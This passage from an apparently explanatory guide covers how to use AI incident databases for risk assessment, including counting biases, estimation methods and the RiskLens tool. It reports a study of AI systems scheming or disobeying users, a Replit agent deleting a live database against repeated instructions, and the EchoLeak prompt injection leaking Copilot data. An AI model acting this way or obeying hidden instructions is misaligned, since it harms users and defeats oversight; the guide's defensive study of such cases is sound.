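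He proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He thinks governments should begin with AI security incidents, because they already have experience of sharing security data and meet less resistance from industry, and could include other harms later. He also wants a blameless culture like aviation's, in which people report failures because they know the purpose is to prevent a repeat.

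The argument is plausible, but McGregor offers no data on companies that stopped keeping records for fear of lawsuits. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies were far more likely to disclose a type of risk when a victim could make them pay for the harm, so legal pressure seems to encourage some openness too. It could have both effects, because a general warning that AI "may" cause harm can protect a company in court, while a detailed account of a particular failure can be used against it. That would explain why companies warn about many risks but report few incidents.

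McGregor's remedy for companies has a more serious weakness. If lawyers privately convert incidents into engineering requirements, the company's next product may be safer, but its customers and competitors learn nothing, and the injured person may lose evidence. Compulsory publication might do more good. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines, where injuries became less common after the law required operators to report their safety records to investors. McGregor could reply that a private record is better than none. He could add, and may well be right, that a law forcing companies to publish their AI failures is unlikely to pass soon.

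Starting with security also has a drawback. It would improve the records of attacks and leaks, which the vulnerability databases already cover best, and leave biased decisions and harmful advice for later. As for a blameless culture, a country could protect an engineer who reports a mistake without protecting the company that made the product.

An assessor who asks a vendor for its "AI incidents" may be told there are none, so it's better to ask how many complaints, bug reports and refunds involved the AI feature, over what period and for how many users.

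### Entries that should not count

Databases also contain entries that an assessor should leave out of a count. Composite narratives, which combine many cases in one entry, can distort the count most. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for self-harm cases involving chatbots and used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry covered. They found two entries covering an estimated two harms for 2024, and 12 entries covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms for 2025.

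Almost all of that increase came from two entries. One concerned a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, not how many were harmed by a chatbot. The other was an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. Of the remaining ten entries, one was another composite narrative, three described safety tests, and only six were cases of individual people.

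Duplicates are easier to recognise but harder to remove consistently. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped similar records dated within 45 days of each other and had a language model decide which described the same incident. They told it to keep records apart when in doubt, because wrongly merging two records loses an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. That is the right choice for someone looking for examples, but it raises incident counts.

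In other entries, nobody has established that AI was involved. The LLM Production Incident Tracker, a list of AI failures, included State v. Smith, a court case that Newsroom America reported on in December 2026. The case involved fictitious citations, which have become a familiar sign of AI use. But the lawyer expressly denied using generative AI to write the passage, and the court did not establish that AI was responsible. The denial could be false, but people invented citations before chatbots existed, so the entry belongs in a separate column for unproven cases.

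The extra entries don't make up for the missing ones, because they concern different harms. Duplicates and composite narratives accumulate around subjects the press covers heavily, while the missing cases are mostly ones it ignores. Both errors overstate how common dramatic harms are relative to quiet ones.

### Estimating the total from two lists

There is a simple way to estimate how many cases two databases have both missed. Biologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. Suppose that one database has 60 cases of some harm, another has 90, and 45 cases appear in both. The first database contains 45 of the second one's 90 cases, so it seems to catch half of all cases. If its 60 cases are half of the total, the total is 120. In general,

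estimated total = (cases in list 1 × cases in list 2) ÷ cases in both.

Together the lists contain 60 + 90 − 45 = 105 different cases, so about 15 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that being in one list doesn't make a case more likely to be in the other. AI incident databases violate this assumption. Popchanovska and colleagues describe AIID, AIAAIC and AIM as collections of incidents reported in the news media, so a case in one has had news coverage and is more likely to be in the others. Suppose that 240 harms occurred and newspapers covered 120 of them. One database includes half of the covered cases (60) and the other includes three quarters (90). If the two selections are independent, 45 cases will be in both. The formula again gives 120, which is the number of harms the newspapers covered. It misses the other 120 because they had no chance of entering either list.

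If newspapers cover a share c of all harms, the formula estimates c times the true total. The estimate is even lower if the databases favour the same famous cases, because that increases the overlap. An estimate from two news-based lists is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Missed matches make the estimate too high. If the assessor recognised only 30 of the 45 shared cases, perhaps because the databases used different dates or titles, the estimate would rise to 180. Anyone using this method should first remove duplicates from each list and match the cases by hand.

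More elaborate versions can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses one to estimate unrecorded deaths at sea. It finds that existing records include about 53% to 72% of fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths, which implies that the missing incidents tend to involve fewer deaths. The sources it uses may still be partly dependent on each other.

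The best way to improve estimates of how many AI incidents a news-based database misses is to compare it with a list that doesn't come from the news. For driverless cars, that list could be the US register of automated-vehicle crashes. For other systems, it could come from court files or complaints a company has received. If the database contains 5 of 50 cases on such a list, it probably misses about nine in ten cases of that kind.

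### Searching social media for missing cases

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for incidents outside the news. They used posts on X, where people often share screenshots of conversations with AI systems. They looked for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend, and also counted related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

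Researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a conversation, and contained a word suggesting deception or alarm. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to treat unclear cases as ordinary errors.

| Stage | Number |
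|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

Removing duplicates mattered because one event accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The researchers checked the larger groups by hand and found that their software had sometimes merged unrelated events.

To test the scoring, two experts and several models rated the same 52 posts. Agreement was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between the chosen model and the experts' consensus. The model judged posts much as the experts did, but a convincing fake screenshot could have fooled both. The evidence was also often modest, as 516 of the 698 incidents had the lowest qualifying score.

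Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that AIID had only a small fraction of these incidents, but give no number. Some of the gap is due to scope, since most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse and AIID's editors might have rejected many of the cases even if someone had submitted them. The rest of the gap suggests that news-based databases can miss most failures of a technical kind that rarely causes serious harm. That kind of failure could matter more than any other to a company about to give an AI agent access to its files.

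The search probably overrepresents coding tools, because people who post about AI on X are often software professionals. Confidentiality rules also prevent many developers from sharing what happens at work. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. But more people were using AI agents by the end, so the increase doesn't show that the systems became more prone to misbehave.

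### Checks for any source

An assessor can apply the following checks to a database, a company's disclosures or a study that uses either.

1. **Follow one imaginary harm through the filters.** Take a harm that the new system might cause and ask who would notice it, who would blame the AI and who would be free to talk. If the answer at any stage is "probably nobody", an empty search result is almost worthless.
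2. **Search for cases already known to be real.** Collect ten from court records, trade publications or colleagues, and see how many the database contains. If it has three, the inclusion probability for such cases is around 30%, though with so small a sample anything from 7% to 65% is plausible. The true figure for all harms is probably lower, because the ten cases had already come to someone's attention.
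3. **Look at where the reports come from.** The AI Incident Database has a "Media Landscape" page that shows how many reports each publication supplied. If nearly all the results are in English, repeat the search in the languages of the planned users.
4. **Allow for late reports.** AIID's "Reporting Lag" page shows the time between each incident and the first report of it. The most recent months will look safer than they were.
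5. **Open every entry that will go into a count.** Remove duplicates, put composite narratives and safety tests in separate lists, and mark cases in which AI involvement is only alleged. Keep the totals from before and after, so that others can see how much the cleaning changed.
6. **Trace the original source.** Two databases that cite the same newspaper article provide one piece of evidence.
7. **Relabel a sample by hand.** Two people should independently classify about 20 entries and compare their answers with each other and with the database. If they can't agree on severity, a chart of severity isn't worth much.
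8. **Find out what changed before trusting a trend.** A new search method, a new language or one energetic volunteer can produce a rise that has nothing to do with AI.

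## Finding past cases that apply to a new system

An incomplete database can still help an assessor identify what could go wrong, because one well-documented failure is enough to add a scenario to the list of risks to consider. The most useful case may involve a different kind of product in a different industry, so searching only by product or sector would miss it.

### Describing the system before searching

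It helps to describe the new system under six headings and run at least one search for each. Suppose a medical clinic plans to let an AI agent handle its appointments:

| Heading | The clinic's agent | What to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Answers messages; books and cancels appointments | Chatbots that gave wrong information; agents that made bookings or purchases |
| Users | Patients, many of them elderly; receptionists | Failures involving older people or people who trusted a wrong answer |
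| Other affected people | Patients who lose a slot; relatives; doctors | Harm to people who never used the system |
| Data | Names, phone numbers, reasons for visits | Leaks of private conversations or health records |
| Permissions | Can edit the live calendar and send texts | Agents that deleted, changed or sent something they shouldn't have |
| Setting | Runs overnight with no staff present | Failures that nobody noticed for hours |

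A search for "healthcare chatbot" would cover the first row and perhaps part of the fourth.

People who don't use the system are easy to forget. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC and found that most harmed someone who was not using the AI system. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that their editors closed the online submission pages. Allmendinger and colleagues describe another case, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. A search limited to complaints from users of writing tools or search engines would miss both cases.

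Category filters can supplement text searches but not replace them. Nobody has applied any of AIID's classification schemes to the whole database (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

### Merging duplicates, reading reports and knowing when to stop

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures and demonstrated attacks involving AI agents, and shows what a thorough search involves. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a person reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. They also set aside 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a source to support them.

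An assessor can do the same on a much smaller scale. Recording which reports went into each merged case lets a colleague undo a mistaken merge.

Kumar and colleagues also record a flaw separately from any later attack that exploits it, and mark whether anyone suffered harm. Of the 285 records that came from responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, only 5 involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. A demonstration is a good reason to add a scenario to the list, but the assessor shouldn't cite it as a case of harm.

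Whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many hardly matters at this stage, since ten identical failures suggest one scenario.

Next, the assessor should read the reports behind each promising case. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 58 reports per AIID incident, so reading everything may be impractical. The best choices are usually the earliest report, the latest one and anything from a court, a regulator or the company, because later documents often correct the first story. The assessor should record what the system could do, what set off the failure, who noticed it and what ended it.

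The search can stop when new queries no longer turn up new types of failure, even if they still turn up new cases. A fifth leak of private chats would add little to the clinic's list, but the first case of an agent texting a patient's diagnosis to the wrong number would add a scenario. A log of each query and the new failure types it turned up makes it easy to see when to stop.

The queries have to differ in substance, though, because rewording the same one will soon produce nothing new, whatever the database contains. Reaching the stopping point also shows only that the sources have run out, so the list still needs the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

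### Judging whether a case transfers

A long list of cases is of little use until the assessor decides which ones apply. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) suggest asking which circumstances enabled the past failure, whether they are present in the new system, and what would prevent a similar outcome.

Kumar and colleagues' registry includes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The table compares the circumstances of that case with those of two hypothetical new systems, the clinic's agent and a tool that suggests code to programmers.

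| Condition behind the deletion | Clinic's booking agent | Code-suggestion tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could change live data | Present: it edits the real calendar | Absent: it can't reach any database |
| Nobody approved each command | Present: it works overnight alone | Absent: a programmer decides what to run |
| The agent ignored repeated instructions not to make changes | Possible: its limits are written in its instructions | Possible, but it can't act on its own |

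The case applies to the clinic, even though booking appointments has nothing to do with programming. It doesn't apply to the code-suggestion tool, even though that tool is in the same sector as the Replit agent. A programmer might still run a destructive command the tool suggested, but that is a different scenario because a person has a chance to catch the mistake.

The question about prevention helps to identify weak controls. The Replit agent made changes after being told repeatedly not to, so telling the clinic's agent never to cancel appointments in bulk would be a weak safeguard. Giving it an account that can cancel only one appointment at a time would be better. If the clinic adopts this control, the risk falls, but the case should stay in the file as the reason for the control. Otherwise somebody may later widen the agent's permissions without knowing why they were narrow.

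Even two failures of the same product can differ in how relevant they are to a new system. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use an example from Paeth and colleagues of two accidents that involved the same autonomous vehicle and similar harm. Unexpected braking caused one accident, and a misidentified stop sign caused the other. The braking case is relevant to a self-driving lorry that will use only motorways, but the stop-sign case mostly isn't. An assessor who filed both under "collision" would lose that distinction.

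When the reports don't show whether a condition was present, the assessor should record "unknown" rather than "no" and try to find out by testing the new system.

### RiskLens: an attempt to automate the search

Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, a tool that recommends past incidents relevant to a new product. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products listed on Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products.

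A language model, GPT-4o, first describes each product and each incident using the same eight features, such as the type of technology and the target users. It must choose exactly one value for each feature from a fixed list. RiskLens then scores how relevant an incident I is to a product P:

score(P, I) = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + β_text × sim + b).

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and incident have the same value for feature i and 0 otherwise, and βᵢ is the weight of that feature. The term sim is the similarity of the two written descriptions, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To set the weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of 50,000 product–incident pairs. They fitted the formula to 40,000 of them and used the rest to check the fit.

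RiskLens was tested on 50 products that were not in its training data, against a simpler method that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o, which was not told which method had produced each recommendation, rated the one from RiskLens as more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%).

RiskLens successfully matched Fryda, a digital wallet, with an incident from another sector, in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account information. The simpler method suggested a dispute over the images used to train Adobe Firefly, an image generator. But RiskLens also missed some connections. For Out Of The Blue, a business intelligence product, it chose a case about ChatGPT's use of conversations for training. The judge preferred the simpler method's choice, naviHealth's use of AI to deny insurance cover for care, because both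 naviHealth's system and Out Of The Blue were involved in decisions with serious consequences.

#### How users changed the criteria

Tang and colleagues then asked 21 graduate students and researchers to assess a product with RiskLens and comment on its recommendations. One participant objected that a case about using personal data "wouldn't really apply" to a company that already had informed consent. Others wanted to know about vulnerable groups, national laws, existing safeguards and how a failure would spread.

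These comments led to 13 new features. The table shows how the weights changed when Tang and colleagues retrained the formula. Four of the new features are at the bottom of the table.

| Feature | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Type of technology | 1.18 | 0.79 |
| Application domain | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Scale of operation | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Deployment setting | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Type of output | 0.76 | 0.41 |
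| Target users | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Model class | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Mode of interaction | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Category of harm | – | 0.56 |
| Cost of mitigation | – | 0.50 |
| Failure mechanism | – | 0.36 |
| Safeguards present | – | 0.21 |

The type of technology fell from first place to third, behind the deployment setting and the application domain. GPT-4o chose the expanded version over the simpler method in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%). Tang and colleagues had also rewritten GPT-4o's judging instructions to reflect the participants' comments, so the rise from 86.2% to 91.4% could come from better recommendations, the new instructions or both.

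The participants rated their own risk assessment plans higher on all 11 measures after using RiskLens. The study had no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so some of the improvement may simply come from spending up to two hours thinking about risk.

#### The test on later data

Tang and colleagues also tested the original version, trained on data up to October 2024, on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o preferred that version's top recommendation for 128 of them (85.3%). This is encouraging because the products had changed a lot, with autonomous agents growing from 1% to 18% of the total.

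But the test shows only that the recommendations still looked relevant, not that the recommended failures later happened to those products. A more demanding test would take products at launch and later check whether their actual incidents resembled the ones RiskLens recommended.

The other main weakness is the reliance on GPT-4o, which described the cases, supplied the training ratings and judged the results. If GPT-4o misjudges relevance, RiskLens could learn the same errors and then score well for repeating them. As a check, one researcher judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified those choices, which matched GPT-4o's 86% of the time (a kappa of 0.71). That is reasonable agreement, but an independent panel would be more convincing. Tang and colleagues also did not compare RiskLens with asking a language model to rank a shortlist, which is probably what many assessors would try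 first.

The formula also gives safeguards a low weight, even though a safeguard often determines whether a past case applies to a new system. It checks only whether the product and the incident have the same label. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recording a safeguard doesn't show whether it would interrupt a particular failure. RiskLens therefore seems best suited to suggesting cases that a person might not think to look for, and the person still has to decide whether they apply.

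### What incidents add to other lists of risks

Assessors often start from a ready-made list, such as the risks in a model's documentation or a catalogue compiled by researchers. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of list with real incidents. They collected 461,181 model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) from the Hugging Face platform.

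Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template blank. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues were left with 2,863 distinct risks.

They then sorted the developers' risk mentions, 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository and 869 AIID incidents into the same seven categories. These are the five for which they report a figure for all three sources:

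| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrated on the other two categories. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned but 27% of incidents, and system failures made up 37% of the risks but 24% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation.

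The evidence for this is strong for developers and malicious use but weaker for researchers. GPT-4o did most of the sorting and matched the repository's human labels only 83% of the time, so a gap of 17% to 22% may not mean much. The press also under-reports slow harms, which lowers their share of incidents, so an assessor shouldn't drop a socioeconomic or environmental risk from a researchers' list just because AIID has few examples.

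Incident records are perhaps most useful for their detail. One model card for a video generator lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which is too vague to act on. AIID has a case in which scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. That record includes the victims, the method and the loss, which is enough to start thinking about controls.

Li and colleagues read their 499 incidents by hand and recorded every failure that contributed to each one. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents, followed by problematic collection or use of data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) and hallucination (56). Users were harmed mostly by faults in development, especially hallucination, while other people were harmed mostly by how someone chose to use the system. Testing a chatbot's answers therefore does a lot to protect its users, but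 much less to protect other people.

The pattern also depends on what the system produces. Hallucination was a common failure for text generators, while malicious use was the most common for systems that produce images, audio or video. Failures often cause harm only in combination. When lawyers presented nonexistent cases in court, the model had invented the cases and the lawyers had not checked them. An assessor who finds such a combination can try to prevent the harm by addressing either failure.

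These figures are a poor guide to severity because Li and colleagues assumed the worst when it was unclear whether anyone had been harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they treated the advice as wrong. An earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds found the opposite pattern, with most harm falling on users and little of it malicious. Li and colleagues think generative AI explains the difference. That is plausible, but the earlier study also used language models to classify its cases, so some of the difference could come from the methods.

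Incidents can also expose gaps in a set of tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark for the security of AI agents. All 1,054 of its test cases involve an attacker who hides instructions in something the agent reads. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker at all, 87 of which caused real harm. A clinic whose agent passed every InjecAgent test would still not know whether it might wipe the calendar unprompted. (Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, but this particular gap is easy to verify.)

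### Why public records often leave the cause open

To judge whether a past failure could recur in a new system, you need to know why it happened, and public records often lack that information. Richards and colleagues found that only 48 of 962 AIID incidents had a report tagged as a public response from a responsible party. In 390 of Kumar and colleagues' 487 records, the sources don't establish whether any safeguard worked or failed, and none of the records includes what tools the agent had access to. Companies may know more, but Popchanovska and colleagues point out that public records don't include every fix companies make privately.

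Few AI incidents are investigated as thoroughly as the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle. Official investigators published detailed reports on that death, and Richards and colleagues cite a study that used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

Ezell and colleagues set out what an investigation of an AI agent would have to cover. They divide the possible causes into three groups:

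- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent: its training data and feedback, its training methods, its standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page containing hostile instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible breakdowns in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term to sort behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

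Suppose the clinic's agent cancels the wrong patient's appointment. It may have overlooked the surname, confused two dates, decided that one patient mattered more, or sent a badly formed command to the calendar. A newspaper would report all four the same way, but each needs a different fix.

To tell such causes apart, investigators need records that outsiders rarely see:

| Information | What it includes | What it can help establish |
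|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, retrieved text, reasoning traces, actions and times | What the agent received and did, and in what order |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings, record of changes, a way to rerun the model | Whether a recent update caused the failure, and whether it happens again |
| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors, the tool's state before and after | Whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the agent used it |

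Even full logs may not show why a model gave an answer, because its written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. Sidhu and colleagues propose adding organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards the company believed were in place.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much can remain unknown about a well-publicised case. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The product's filters stopped neither the hostile email nor the leak, but Ezell and colleagues couldn't determine whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The answer affects which defences would work in another product. Labelling outside text as untrusted might solve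 the first problem but would do little about the second.

The logs of an ordinary failure can also be deleted before a journalist hears about it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

An assessor who can't determine the cause can still list the plausible causes and test the new system for each. For EchoLeak, the clinic could send its agent messages with hidden instructions, some disguised as ordinary requests and some obviously hostile, and see which ones it follows. The clinic should also decide before launch which logs to keep and for how long, since storing patients' sensitive messages creates its own privacy risk.

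## Estimating how often harm occurs

A relevant past case shows that a harm is possible, but an assessor also has to judge how often to expect it. Rising counts of reports are ambiguous evidence. According to TIME, reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, more people used it, or more of the harm reached the press.

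### Why counts can rise while systems get safer

The expected number of records equals exposure times harm rate times inclusion probability, so a change in any of the three changes the count. Here is an invented example for a chatbot:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
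| Inclusion probability | 5% | 7.5% | × 1.5 |
| Expected records | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The database has three times as many records in the second year, although each conversation is half as risky. The total also matters, since twice as many people were harmed. A regulator may care most about the 400 harms, while a company deciding whether to use the chatbot needs the rate of 10 per million conversations.

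Something similar seems to have happened with driverless cars. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant reports in the US crash register for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

The 2025 mileage is rough because it was scaled up from one company's figures, Waymo's, using two estimates of its share of all driverless miles (49% and 68%). The lower share alone would give a rate of about 4.4 and the higher about 7.5, so the rate falls either way. A bigger problem is that in June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. This lowered the inclusion probability halfway through the second year, which could account for part of the drop in the rate.

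News-based counts are much less accurate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AIID's self-driving incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California. AIID had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't raise it much. The two sources don't cover exactly the same events, since AIID's incidents include Teslas under human supervision and some crashes outside California. Still, AIID's monthly count would have been almost useless for judging whether driverless cars were getting safer.

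### The method of Mengesha and colleagues

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate harm from exposure using public data. Their method starts with a "monitoring question" in four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. A clinic might ask how many patients (subject) who message its booking agent (opportunity) lose an appointment through the agent's error (risk event) each month (timeframe).

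The wording of the question determines what data the assessor needs. If the question is too narrow, most database entries will match only part of it. For example, a search for teenagers who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot would return many cases involving adults or nonfatal attempts. Many partial matches suggest that the assessor should consider a broader question.

The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. The method ranks the evidence in four tiers:

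| Tier | Basis for the estimate | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the figure, such as a crash register |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | No single source is complete |
| 3 | A range from experts | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | None | Experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Tier 4 is itself a finding, because it means that nobody can currently support a number. The final result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

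At Tier 2, incident databases supply a lower bound, provided that the assessor has first removed duplicates and composite narratives.

The last step compares the two periods. The directions in which exposure and the harm rate moved determine the class:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

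If either trend is unknown or too close to flat, the question is "Unclassifiable". The label "Mitigating" can sound too reassuring, because total harm may still be growing and the label doesn't establish that any safeguard caused the fall in the rate.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute figures because a constant bias cancels out. If a source records 2% of harms in each of two years, the ratio between the years is still correct. But a new reporting rule or a surge in press interest can change the bias within months.

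### The chatbot self-harm study

The main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The aim is to estimate how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, had the AI system encouraging such thoughts or behaviour, or failing to discourage them.

Split by year, the database matches described earlier look like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
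| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

Raw matches rose sixfold in AIID and almost tenfold in AIM. Individual cases tripled in both, though the numbers are too small for that to mean much. The composite narratives described earlier distorted AIID's estimated number of harms far more.

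Even a perfectly cleaned count would be far too low, because the press rarely learns of a bad answer unless somebody gets hurt. Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimates from usage figures:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the US. After scaling up for other chatbots by their share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly US users rose from 34 million to 243 million.
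2. **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That would be 51,000 of the 34 million users in a week. Adding up the months gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harmful conversations.** From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

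The harm rate therefore fell from 2.4/4 = 0.60 to 4/12 = 0.33, while harmful conversations rose by two thirds. (The paper misprints the ratio between the two rates as 3/1.7. It should be 1.7/3, or about 0.57.)

To allow for uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from these ranges and classified each result. The final weights were 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

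On these assumptions, the rate clearly falls in about 82% of the draws and clearly rises in about 14%. The method treats only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable and divides it between Mitigating and Escalating, so the 58.6% is not the chance that the rate fell. The rule is cautious, and reading its weights as ordinary probabilities would underestimate the evidence for a fall.

#### How well the assumptions hold up

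Mengesha and colleagues assumed the harm rate in this study rather than measuring it. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's test results, so the 0.60 rate for 2024 is the test figure they put in. If their number of users were wrong by half, harm and exposure would both change by half and the rate would stay the same. Their random draws ignore this connection because they vary harm and exposure independently. Whether the rate really fell depends almost entirely on how well OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations.

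There is reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI used "challenging" conversations, which are probably harder to handle than typical ones, so 0.60 may be much too high. The company published its results partly as graphs or relative changes, and had none for models before GPT-4o. Long conversations can also degrade a model's responses, although the later models handle them better. The 0.15% figure has a similar weakness because it dates from late 2025 but is used for both years.

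The boldest assumption is that one company's figures apply to all the others. Suppose that other chatbots handled 40% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and did not improve at all, so that they still responded badly 60% of the time. The overall rate for 2025 would then be

0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.60 ≈ 0.44,

and there would have been about 5.3 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. The rate still falls from 0.60, so the direction of the trend survives this test, but the size of the fall does not.

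An average can also understate the risk to the most vulnerable users. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, and Character AI, a service popular with them, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Its characters tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. For a companion app aimed at teenagers, 0.33 would be a poor starting point, and the rate may not be falling.

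### Why attacks and scams are harder to measure

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. Reports by Verizon, a telecommunications company, listed 117 breaches at such companies in the first year and 50 in the second. Over the same period, breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The reports did not give the victim's size for most of the breaches in the sector, so the fall at large companies may not reflect a real decline.

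The exposure was even less clear. It should include every attack, successful or not, but companies tend to deal with failed attacks internally. In Verizon's data, breaches made up 87% of the recorded incidents at large financial companies in the first year and 96% in the second. These shares are high because failed attacks rarely reach Verizon, not because nearly every attack succeeds. No source recorded which attacks used AI.

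Harm and exposure are also hard to measure for deepfake investment scams. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, though victims often can't tell whether a scammer used it. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure grew faster than harm, which would mean a falling harm rate, but they rightly declined to classify it as falling because this was a guess.

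The number of US internet users is easy to find but has hardly changed since 2023. If they had used it as the exposure, any increase in fraud would have looked like an increase in the harm rate, even if scammers had only sent more messages. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues tried another substitute, the number of "stars" GitHub users had given to eight popular tools. They acknowledge that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools rather than the risk itself.

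The same difficulty arises with unintended harm. Mengesha and colleagues also declined to estimate how often facial recognition errors lead to wrongful arrests, because there is no full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. In all these cases, somebody could collect the missing figure. For example, a bank can log attempted fraud against its own customers and calculate what share succeeds.

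### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD divides its incident count by the total number of AI-related events in the news, which it can measure. Its *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI news events is stable.

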